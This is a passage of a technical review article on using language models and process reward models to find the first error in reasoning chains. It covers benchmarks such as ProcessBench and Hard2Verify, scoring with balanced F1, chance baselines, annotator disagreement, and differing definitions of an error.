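# Language models as verifiers of step-by-step reasoning written by others

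## The task of finding the first error and how it is scored

Language models can check reasoning as well as produce it. To check reasoning, a model receives a problem and a reasoning chain, which is a solution, argument or proof that someone else has written as a sequence of steps. It must determine whether the reasoning holds and, if it does not, identify the first step that fails. Any model or program that does this is a verifier. Most research on verifiers concerns mathematics, and another language model usually writes the chain, though sometimes a student does.

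Comparing the final answer with a known one takes much less work than reading the steps, and a short program can do it for many problems. But a proof has no short answer to compare, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions written by open models of the time. Among solutions with the correct final answer, the experts found an error in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

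Several practical uses depend on reading the steps, including grading, training models, tutoring, and overseeing AI systems. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier on expert annotations and uses it to grade models' university-level proofs. Reinforcement learning on open-ended problems needs a judgment on every attempt, which human experts cannot supply at that scale. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), competition proofs took hired annotators an average of 90 minutes each to grade and another 63 to review. Tutoring software needs to locate a mistake before it can give a useful hint, so *GRADE* (2026), a method for evaluating AI tutors, includes a check on whether the tutor's reply pinpoints where the student went wrong. Reading the steps also matters for overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot easily check themselves. *The Answer Is Not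 the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) uses flawed physics solutions as a harmless stand-in for the worrying case in which a system's output looks acceptable but the process behind it is not.

### The task and an example

Given a chain of n steps numbered from 0 to n − 1, the verifier outputs the index of the first error, or −1 if there is none. The first error is the earliest unsound step under a stated definition of error, which varies between datasets. Zheng and colleagues gave the task this form, and their dataset of 3,400 expert-labeled solutions became a standard test for it.

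In one item, the problem is to find the integer n, with 0 ≤ n ≤ 180, such that cos n° = cos 568°. A small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote the solution.

- Step 0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°. This is true.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° and concludes that cos 568° = cos 208°. This is also true.
- Step 2 claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and so that cos 208° = cos(−28°). The claim is false. The correct identity has a minus sign: cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ.
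- Step 3 uses the fact that cos(−θ) = cos θ to turn cos(−28°) into cos 28°.

The label is 2. The solution leads to n = 28, but cos 28° is about 0.88 and cos 208° is about −0.88. The right answer is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°. A verifier that outputs 2 is fully correct. An output of 3 correctly indicates that the solution has an error but puts it in the wrong step, and an output of −1 misses the error. Zheng and colleagues print a check of this item by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. It accepted steps 0 and 1, expressed doubt about the identity in step 2, then tried θ = 30°, found that cos 150° and cos 30° have opposite signs, and returned 2.

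Step 3 shows why the task stops at the first error. The step is valid on its own, because cosine is an even function, but it carries forward a false result. Whether to call such a step correct is a matter of convention, and Zheng and colleagues avoided the question by labelling only the earliest error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards from its dataset every step after the first incorrect one.

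### Three tasks that papers often merge

Finding the first error is one of three tasks that take the same input. The other two are judging whether the whole chain is valid or flawed and judging every step. Labels for every step also determine the chain's validity and the location of the first error, because the chain is valid if all its steps are, and the first error is the first step with a negative label. The index of the first error determines whether the chain is valid, but not whether the later steps are correct. A verdict of "flawed" on the whole chain does not show where the first error is.

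A verifier's scores can differ a lot between labeling each step, judging the whole solution, and locating the first error. Pandit and colleagues tested all three tasks on 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, counting any step that builds on an error as an error itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 93.67% of the flawed solutions but correctly located the first error in only 62.66% of them. Some of the gap arises because the verdicts came from a prompt that asked for a label for every step, while the locations came from one that asked directly for the index of the first error. When Pandit and colleagues took the index from the step labels instead, GPT-5's overall score on location rose by about six points. Weaker models often did worse with this change, so the better prompt depends on the model.

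Models also tend to score higher at judging every step than at finding the first error. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test on the logs of tool-using agents, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The paper suggests that an early mistake makes many later steps wrong, and that it is easier to recognize those later errors than to find where they began.

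A verifier can also score well on individual steps but poorly on whole chains. Suppose it accepts each sound step with probability 95%, independently of the others. It then accepts a sound ten-step chain only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. In practice, false alarms are probably not independent, so the drop may be smaller, but a step-level score should never be used in place of a chain-level one.

### Critics and process reward models

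A critic, one of the two main kinds of verifier in this literature, is a general language model that checks the reasoning in writing. It receives the problem, the numbered steps and an instruction to find the earliest error. It usually writes out some reasoning, then answers with a step index, and its text can explain what is wrong with the step. Some critics have had further training for this task, but prompting alone is enough.

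A process reward model (PRM) is trained, usually on chains with step labels, to score each step, and it need not write an explanation. To locate the first error with a PRM, the experimenter picks a threshold and takes the index of the first step that scores below it, or −1 if no step does. Raising the threshold makes the verifier stricter on every step. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold for two PRMs by maximising each PRM's overall score on grade-school problems. For the larger one, Skywork-PRM-7B, a threshold fitted to the OlympiadBench problems would have raised its overall score there from 22.9 to 27.1.

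### The rates and balanced F1

A verifier can accept flawed chains of reasoning (over-acceptance) or reject sound ones (over-strictness). *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls these failures under-critical and over-critical. A verifier can reduce either failure by committing more of the other, so scoring needs at least two numbers.

In an invented test set of 100 chains, 60 are flawed and 40 are valid. A verifier passes 36 of the valid chains and flags 30 of the flawed ones, 24 of them at the right step.

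- Its acceptance rate on valid chains is 36/40 = 90%.
- Its rejection rate on flawed chains, which counts a flag wherever the verifier places the error, is 30/60 = 50%.
- Its localization rate, which counts only exact hits on the labelled first error, is 24/60 = 40%.

The usual summary is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the score on valid chains and the score on flawed chains:

balanced F1 = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

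Here A is the acceptance rate, 90%. For detection, R is the rejection rate, 50%, and the result is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4 = 64.3%. For localization, R is the localization rate, 40%, and the result is 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 / 1.3 = 55.4%. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two inputs, so the detection result is below balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of 90% and 50%, which is 70%.

The table compares this verifier with others that never read the chain. Raw accuracy is the share of all 100 chains that a verifier correctly labels as valid or flawed. The last row assumes every chain has ten steps.

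| Verifier | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Localization rate | Raw accuracy | Balanced F1, detection | Balanced F1, localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90% | 50% | 40% | 66% | 64.3% | 55.4% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | varies | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin, then names a random step | 50% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% | 9.1% |

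A verifier that accepts every chain gets 40% raw accuracy, and one that flags every chain gets 60%, because 40% of the chains in the test set are valid and 60% contain errors. Balanced F1 gives both verifiers 0. The standard F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would give the verifier that accepts everything 57.1% if valid chains were the target class. Zheng and colleagues call their harmonic mean "F1"; Pandit and colleagues added "balanced" to prevent confusion with the standard score.

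Two models from 2024 came close to approving every solution or none on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed 99.1% of valid solutions but located only 2.1% of errors, for a balanced F1 of 4.1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed 1.5% of valid solutions and located 32.4% of errors, for an F1 of 2.8.

A single score also doesn't show which of the two rates is low. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), one verifier caught 79% of omitted steps and raised false alarms on 20% of clean chains when its prompt was built around a list of error types. With a prompt that targeted omissions, it caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the clean chains. By the formula above, the first prompt scores 79.5% and the second 64.3%, the same as the invented verifier with the opposite rates (90% acceptance, 50% rejection). Someone screening proofs before an expert reads them might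 well prefer the second prompt, while a tutor who does not want to discourage students would avoid it. Balanced F1 cannot settle that choice, so both rates should be reported with it.

### What counts as chance

The chance level for a yes-or-no verdict is a balanced F1 of 50%, because a coin toss passes half of the valid chains and flags half of the flawed ones, whatever the proportion of each.

Naming the right step by luck is harder. A guesser that knows a chain of n steps is flawed and picks a step at random is right with probability 1/n. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, measured this baseline by simulation on sets of solutions that were all wrong. Random picks found the first error 18.32% of the time where solutions averaged about 6 steps, and 9.52% where they averaged about 13. If the guesser must also decide whether to flag the chain and does so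 by coin toss, its localization rate halves to 1/(2n). Its balanced F1 is then 1/(n + 1), which gives the 9.1% in the table.

Pandit and colleagues use 50% as the random-guessing baseline for locating the first error too, so they describe PRMs as performing far below chance. But their solutions average 9.3 steps, so random guessing would score roughly 10%. The best PRM's score of 37.28 is weak but well above chance.

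Even 1/n can be too low a baseline, because errors are not spread evenly across steps. In ProcessBench they cluster in the early steps, so a rule that always names some early step would beat a random pick. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports an extreme case in AI agent logs, where always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, largely because of how annotators assigned the labels. The paper recommends reporting a method's gain over the best rule of this kind.

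Yeadon and colleagues correct for chance differently, using the skill score (L − C) / (1 − C), where L is the localization rate and C is the rate expected if the same number of flags were placed on random steps. C depends on how often a verifier flags a step, since it can't locate an error by luck in a chain it passes. Without the answer key, their eight verifiers located 26.1% of errors on average, for a skill score of 0.199. Counting flags one step before or after the error as correct raised the localization rate by 11 percentage points, but the chance rate by almost 14.

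### Names that change meaning

Many papers call the acceptance rate the true positive rate (TPR) and the rejection rate the true negative rate (TNR), treating a valid chain as the "positive" case. Other papers treat an error as the positive case, just as disease is the positive case in medical testing, and this swaps the two names. For example, Yeadon and colleagues use "sensitivity", another word for the true positive rate, to mean the share of flawed chains that a verifier flags. *Critical or Compliant?* follows the same convention.

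The two usages can give similar scores to verifiers that behave in opposite ways. In Hard2Verify's first-error task, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has a true positive rate of 97.62% because it passes nearly everything. In Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, a DeepSeek model has a sensitivity of 97.2% because it flags nearly everything, including 92% of the clean solutions. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) avoids this confusion by using "Correct Accuracy" for valid chains and "Error Accuracy" for flawed ones.

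"TNR" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the rejection rate or the localization rate. Zhou and colleagues use it for the rate at which a verifier names the right step. Kong and colleagues report one version that scores only the verdict and a stricter one that also compares the verifier's reasons and error location with the experts'. The stricter version is 12.3 points lower on average across the models they tested.

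## What counts as the first error

The label on a flawed chain depends on how its annotators defined an error. A short invented chain shows how far apart the labels can be. The problem is to find the largest integer that divides n³ − n for every odd integer n, and the right answer is 24.

- Step 0 factors n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and asserts that this is divisible by 8 for every odd n. The claim is true, but the step gives no reason for it.
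- Step 1 decides to compare only the values at n = 7 and n = 9.
- Step 2 computes these values correctly as 336 and 720. It also remarks that n = 5 would give 130. The true value is 120, but nothing later uses it.
- Step 3 finds that the greatest common divisor of 336 and 720 is 48, and concludes that 48 divides n³ − n for every odd n. This is false, since n = 3 gives 24.
- Step 4 answers 48.

Four definitions from the literature put the first error of this chain at four different steps.

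In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues grade as strictly as a mathematics competition does. A step that relies on a result earns no credit unless the chain has justified that result. Step 0 fails because the chain omits the justification, though a short one would be enough (n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4).

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to identify the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. Step 1 states nothing false, but the solver can't reach 24 without dropping the restriction to the values at 7 and 9.

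In their study of physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues count the earliest false assertion as the first error, even if it is irrelevant or a later step corrects it. They don't count an incomplete justification or a proposed approach as an error, so by their definition the first error is the remark about n = 5 in step 2.

Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction or an added justification would fix. The gap in step 0 and the slip in step 2 are recoverable, but the jump in step 3 from two cases to all odd numbers is fatal.

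Two widely used datasets leave more to judgment. One is PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 step labels introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Annotators could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. Step 1 fits that description. Anyone using the data can later count neutral labels as positive, which puts the first error at step 2, or as negative, which puts it at step 1.

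ProcessBench lists four types of error: mathematical (such as a wrong calculation), logical (such as an unwarranted assumption), conceptual, and completeness. A missing justification counts only if it affects the validity of the solution, so step 0 would probably pass. An annotator might then mark the first error at step 1, as an unwarranted assumption, or at step 2, where the wrong number appears. Zheng and colleagues told their experts to go beyond the list and use their own expertise.

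| Source of the definition | First error | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Step 0 | A claim without sufficient support fails |
| Uesato and colleagues | Step 1 | The solver must undo the step to reach the answer |
| Lightman and colleagues | Step 1 or 2 | Depends on how the user treats neutral labels |
| Zheng and colleagues | Step 1 or 2 | Depends on the annotator's judgment |
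| Yeadon and colleagues | Step 2 | Earliest false assertion, however harmless |
| Kong and colleagues | Step 3 | First error that invalidates the argument |

### Whether to stop at the first error

Kong and colleagues have experts read the whole chain because proofs written by models often contain minor slips before the fatal error. An annotator who stopped at the first error might record a trivial slip and miss the fatal one. The experts therefore record the recoverable errors, the first fatal error and suggested corrections.

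Lightman and colleagues labeled steps only up to the first incorrect one, because finding that step takes about as much work as deciding whether the solution is correct. Yeadon and colleagues chose the earliest false step to avoid a second, less reliable judgment about which error mattered most. Their pilot gives some support to this concern. They also asked annotators for the type of error and a rating of the solution's coherence, but dropped both questions because the answers hardly varied. The coherence rating took its most common value in 92.2% of judgments.

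This choice also affects whether a chain counts as flawed. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 solutions that reached the correct answer despite a false step. In eight, the false step was in an exploratory passage or the model repaired it. In seven it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic error that left the result unchanged. Only two had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. Someone who counted only fatal errors might pass most of the other 22.

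Distinguishing fatal from recoverable errors seems worth the extra work when grading a proof, because it is close to what a mathematician wants to know. The earliest false step is easier to define, which suits training or testing a verifier on short solutions. A dataset that records both, as Kong and colleagues' does, allows either use.

### What happens when conventions clash

A verifier can learn one convention and then lose points on a benchmark that uses another. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step both in words and in a formal version, and the first formal step that fails for a mathematical reason marks the first error. This method can mark a true step as the error because it has too little justification, while ProcessBench might accept the same step.

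One copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on the Lean labels and another on PRM800K, with the same method and number of updates. The copy trained on Lean labels did better on Hard2Verify, where unsupported claims count as errors, with a balanced accuracy of 72.8% against 63.1%. The PRM800K copy did better on ProcessBench, with a balanced F1 of 83.0 against 74.9. The model had scored 74.3 on ProcessBench before this training, so the Lean labels added almost nothing there.

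Conflicting conventions would explain this pattern, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. PRM800K also covers most of the MATH test problems, from which ProcessBench drew one of its four parts. Some of the Lean labels are doubtful under any convention. In an audit of 30 steps flagged as unjustified assumptions, another language model judged 13 to be correct and justified.

### Steps that follow from a mistake

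How the steps after the first error are labeled affects every score that counts individual steps, though it doesn't change which step is the first error. Uesato and colleagues label all steps after the first major mistake as incorrect, because they count a step as correct only if the reasoning so far is correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do the same. Pandit and colleagues fail a later step if it derives from the mistake, so in principle a step that doesn't depend on the mistake can still pass.

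*BioPRM* (2026), a verifier for laboratory protocols, does not automatically count the unchanged steps after an early error as wrong. This suits protocols because an instruction to label the tubes can be correct even if an earlier step gives the wrong temperature. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) labels each step of science solutions separately because models' solutions often contain several unrelated errors.

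A good verifier can score badly if it follows a different labeling rule from the one the test uses. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instruct verifiers to mark every step after the first error as incorrect. The standard score of the PRMBench test treats only the faulty steps themselves as incorrect, so it would have penalized every model for following the instruction. The researchers scored the location of the first error instead.

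### How often annotators agree

Experts given the same definition of the first error still often choose different steps. For ProcessBench, three experts with doctoral-level training read each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same label. Among the Omni-MATH solutions in the final dataset, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the valid ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. For grade-school problems, the figures were 95.9% and 66.7%. Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because the experts must agree on which step is wrong, as well as that there is an error. But they disagreed this often even with reference solutions to help them.

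These percentages exclude the hardest cases. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three of five experts agreed. Across all four parts of the dataset, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the remaining solutions, or about 46% of all annotated solutions, including those discarded.

The physics study shows more directly that annotators disagree most about which step contains the error. In its pilot, six annotators independently read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% on whether the reasoning contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighboring steps counted as a match.

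In the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a structured debate between two language models. For 79.3% of solutions, the two sets of labels agreed on whether there was an error. Where both identified a step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random placement. So the labels contain information about where an error is, but much less than about whether one exists.

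The share of solutions counted as flawed can depend heavily on how many raters must find an error. Uesato and colleagues estimated how often solutions with correct final answers contained a bad step. For one model, the estimate was 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

### What discarding disputed items does to a benchmark

Discarding disputed solutions makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier. The solutions that experts dispute are probably the ones with subtle or debatable errors, and verifiers will encounter such errors in practice. Yeadon and colleagues checked the effect using 19 flawed solutions for which the physicists, the model debate and the final label agreed on the location of the error. Without the answer key, verifiers located 38.2% of these errors on average, compared with 26.1% of errors in the full set. The higher rate reflects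 both cleaner labels and clearer errors, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The ProcessBench procedure also leaves many labels in dispute. For 26.6% of its flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the experts needed a fifth vote to reach agreement, so two of the five rejected the final label. For another 25.6%, one of four rejected it. Across all the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, an expert matched the final label about 83% of the time on average, and this figure is inflated because each expert's own vote helped decide the label. A verifier with a localization rate in the 80s on this part may therefore be near the limit of what the labels can measure. Above that, a higher score could reflect better reasoning or just a closer match to the majority's habits.

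Instead of discarding a disputed solution, researchers can have someone settle the dispute. Yeadon and colleagues did this for 42 of their 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that had a correct answer and a false step. The lead author decided without seeing which side had proposed which label. This keeps the hard cases, but their labels rest largely on one person's judgment.

Benchmarks would be more useful if they kept disputed items in a separate subset and published every expert's vote. When a verifier picks a different step from the label, readers could then see whether a minority of experts had picked the same step or none had.

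### Where one step ends and the next begins

Some disagreement about the location of the first error comes from how a dataset divides a chain into steps. If steps 1 and 2 of the invented chain were a single step, the definitions of Uesato and Yeadon would give the same step as the first error.

Models break their solutions into paragraphs inconsistently, so a paragraph may hold a fragment of a thought or several inferences. Zheng and colleagues removed the original line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. It altered the text of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they dropped those whose final answer changed. Ai and colleagues used the same model and had people segment the solutions it altered. Other researchers control the steps as the solution is written. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put one step on each line, while Yeadon and colleagues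 asked for one logical operation per numbered step.

Dividing a solution into longer steps makes it easier to pick the right step by chance and leaves fewer cases where the error could belong to either of two adjacent steps. It also makes a correct answer less useful, because the reader still has to find the error within the step. Ai and colleagues report an average of 20.8 steps per solution in their benchmark and 7.1 in ProcessBench, so localization rates on the two are not comparable.

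### Passages that the chain abandons or corrects

Reasoning-trained models try approaches, drop them and go back to check earlier work. In the physics pilot, how to treat these passages caused more disagreement than anything else. Yeadon and colleagues settled on a rule that allows a chain to test an approach and abandon it, but still counts any false claim along the way as an error. In one solution, the model claimed that a certain matrix had rank one, calculated several steps later that its rank was d, and then reached the correct bound. The early claim is labeled the first error even though the final derivation does not use it.

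The rule is clear, but it fits long exploratory reasoning poorly, because a chain with many abandoned attempts will often contain an early false claim that has little bearing on whether its conclusion is correct. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench, a dataset of 1,236 chains of this kind that average 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words). They split each chain at blank lines, then had GPT-4 group the resulting steps into sections that each cover one subtask, about 16 per chain.

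Annotators recorded whether each section starts a new strategy, whether it helps to reach the answer, and at which step its first error appears, if it has one. They also marked where the model reflects on its earlier work and whether that reflection is correct. About 27% of sections were redundant. About 68% of reflections did not lead to the right answer, so a verifier cannot assume that an apparent self-check has fixed anything.

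DeltaBench's main score covers all faulty sections, but He and colleagues also measured how often models found the first one. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the models they tested, identified the first error in 57.0% of chains and at least one error in 69.2%. For long chains, section labels seem more useful than a single index because they distinguish a mistake in an abandoned attempt from one that the answer depends on.

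### Where an error enters and where it shows

A mistake can look acceptable at the step that introduces it and cause a visible problem only later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* calls these two steps the origin and the exposure of the error. In its example, a medical chain about a boy with type 1 diabetes, step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim, steps 3 and 4 are plausible, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic. A baseline that checks the steps in order identified step 5 as the first error, but the label was step 2. That label depends on the definition of an error, because Yeadon and colleagues would not count step 2 if its claim is merely unsupported.

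Verifiers also flag some natural errors late. When the verifiers in the physics study read flawed solutions without the answer key, they placed the error after its labeled position in 20.9% of verdicts and before it in 14.7%. But they missed the error completely in 38.3% of cases, so late exposure explains only some of their failures.

The paper's method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), prompts a language model to run two tests on each step. The incoming test checks whether the problem and the earlier accepted steps support the step. The outgoing test checks whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. PRO rejects a step that fails the incoming test. If a step fails only the outgoing test, PRO splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and tests the pieces again.

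The search starts from the earliest problem that survives. The model proposes up to five candidate origins from anywhere in the chain, and PRO makes sure this problem is among them. PRO then rewrites each candidate and repeats the tests to see whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. The model uses the results to rank the candidates.

The table compares PRO with Graph of Verification (GoV), the forward-checking baseline. The scores are balanced F1 for localization, calculated from the paper's accuracies on valid and flawed chains. All four models are open and date from 2024 or 2025.

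| Model | Grade-school math, GoV | Grade-school math, PRO | Medical, GoV | Medical, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.3 | 79.1 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82.1 | 83.2 | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 79.1 | 80.1 | 21.8 | 41.3 |

On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, PRO gains about 0.6 points on average. With Qwen2.5-72B, it located 12 more errors than GoV but rejected 13 more valid solutions. The average gain on medical chains is much larger, at almost 10 points, although PRO also accepted fewer valid chains with every model. The medical errors are artificial. The experimenters corrupted 225 sound chains and used the position of the corruption as the label. On an artificial arithmetic task, PRO was one point behind GoV on the smallest problems and about ten ahead on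 the largest. This fits the idea that looking ahead helps more when an error can affect more later steps.

Two theorems accompany the method. Let s be the first step that fails the incoming test, and e the first step that fails either test. The first theorem states that e is never later than s and is sometimes earlier, which is true because e is the minimum of a larger set. The second states that no rule using only the incoming results can always recover e, and its proof constructs two chains with the same incoming results but different outgoing ones. The second theorem is also true, but it follows almost directly from the definition of e, which uses the outgoing results.

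Neither theorem concerns the true first error, as the paper acknowledges. An earlier flag is an improvement only if it is closer to where the error began, and with perfect tests it would not be. A step supported by the problem and sound earlier steps is itself sound, so the first unsound step is exactly the first to fail the incoming test. A failed outgoing test at a supported step would flag sound reasoning. The fault might lie in the next step, or there might be no fault, because the next step may rest on an earlier result. Looking ahead can therefore help when the incoming test is unreliable, as it is with real models, or when the definition counts a supported step as an error because the solver must later undo it, as in step 1 of the invented chain.

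The paper's experiments give mixed evidence on whether the outgoing test helps. With Qwen2.5-32B on the grade-school problems, the pipeline scored 68.6 without the outgoing test, the finer check or the ranking of candidates. Adding the outgoing test and the finer check lowered the score to 57.8. Adding the ranking as well raised it to 79.1, and removing only the outgoing test from this full method lowered it to 69.3. The outgoing test seems useful as evidence for the final ranking but harmful as a detector on its own. The full method only matched GoV on these problems.

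## General language models as critics and what reasoning training changed

A prompted critic's accuracy depends on what it does before it gives its verdict. Models that answer without long reasoning often repeat the step they are supposed to check. Zhou and colleagues looked at failed checks by Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, with its long reasoning switched off. In one, the solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The critic restated the calculation without redoing it and accepted the step. In another, the critic rejected a correct area calculation because it disagreed about which side of a rectangle counts as the length.

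Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model leaned towards a verdict before it wrote its comments on a step. To test this, they had the model check each flawed solution 16 times and kept those where it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted every step. They then recorded the model's internal activations at the blank line just before its comments on the faulty step, and used the average difference between successful and failed checks as a direction in activation space. Pushing the activations in that direction at every blank line cut missed errors by up to a third. A second direction, built in the same way from sound solutions, cut false rejections by up to 56.5%. The written comments also changed, and now included the corrected arithmetic. So the comments partly follow from a leaning that exists before the model writes them, at least in this small model with its long reasoning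 off.

A reasoning-trained model writes a long passage before its verdict, in which it can recompute a result, try a special case or return to an earlier step. In the earlier cosine example, QwQ-32B-Preview went through several true identities that didn't settle the question, then tested a specific angle. If it had stopped before that test, it would have written down a doubt with no evidence to support it.

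### The ProcessBench results of late 2024

The first large comparison of critics suggested that reasoning training helped a lot. In late 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested general models on ProcessBench, including two early reasoning-trained models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The table gives the rates for Omni-MATH, the part on which most models scored lowest, and the average balanced F1 for localization across all four parts.

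| Critic | Acceptance rate, Omni-MATH | Localization rate, Omni-MATH | Balanced F1, Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 91.7% | 74.8% | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 68.0% | 55.7% | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 45.2% | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90.9% | 36.6% | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.5% | 28.2% | 43.0 | 58.0 |

The comparison favors the open models, because their verdicts are majority votes over eight runs, while GPT-4o and o1-mini had one run each. This matters most for QwQ. With a single run that always picks the most likely next word, its average falls from 71.5 to 49.1, below both GPT-4o and the 58.5 that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gets under the same conditions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size without reasoning training, trails QwQ by 22 points with voting but by only 4 without it. Always picking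 the most likely word may work poorly for long reasoning, so the single run probably understates what QwQ can do. Still, o1-mini's lead is the only one in this table that voting could not have inflated.

### Hard2Verify

ProcessBench has two limits as a test of newer critics. Its solutions come from 2024 open models, whose mistakes are often easy to spot, and only about 10% of its problems are open-ended. On the rest, a critic that knows the final answer can use it as a shortcut. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to remove both limits.

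The researchers took 80 problems from ten sources, all made public in 2024 or 2025. Almost half come from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and others come from the 2025 IMO and the Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one step-by-step solution per problem, without web search or code. After the researchers removed unusable responses, such as those with a few long, dense steps, 200 solutions remained, of which 78.5% answer open-ended questions.

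A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labeled every step. They had the official solutions for reference, and each solution they graded went through an initial grading and three rounds of review. The work took over 500 hours. They marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct and 780 incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

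The table shows part of the results. The first two columns cover the task of labeling every step, and the last three cover locating the first error. Critics that had a reasoning setting ran at the highest one. The bottom four have no reasoning training.

| Critic | Correct steps passed | Incorrect steps flagged | Acceptance rate | Localization rate | Balanced F1, localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
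| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.6% | 49.4% | 60.6 |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 73.8% | 46.8% | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 97.4% | 47.7% | 85.7% | 36.1% | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3% | 47.6% | 76.2% | 32.3% | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 81.0% | 26.0% | 39.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 96.0% | 27.6% | 78.6% | 19.6% | 31.4 |
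| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 92.9% | 12.0% | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.8% | 15.3% | 42.9% | 10.1% | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.4% | 10.1% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5 |

Weak critics fail by accepting nearly every step. All the critics in the table accept between 88% and 98% of correct steps, but the share of incorrect steps they flag falls from 79% at the top of the table to 10% at the bottom. Llama-3.3-70B located the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions, though it had averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues note that the critics' ranking roughly follows how well they solve hard problems.

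Small differences in this table mean little. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are valid, so one verdict changes the acceptance rate by 2.4 points. GPT-5 accepted 33 of the valid solutions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 88%. The localization rates are more precise because they are based on 158 solutions, and the gap between GPT-4.1's 12% and GPT-5's 63% is far too large to be noise.

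Pandit and colleagues also read the verdicts of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open critics of its size, on several olympiad problems. It tended to accept claims that the solution had only partly proved. For example, it approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an identity for all inputs but established it at only one, and didn't mention the gap. It also approved a step in which Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out.

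### How much comes from reasoning training

All four models without reasoning training are at the bottom of the table, but they also differ from the others in age, size and training data. Three kinds of comparison hold more of these factors fixed.

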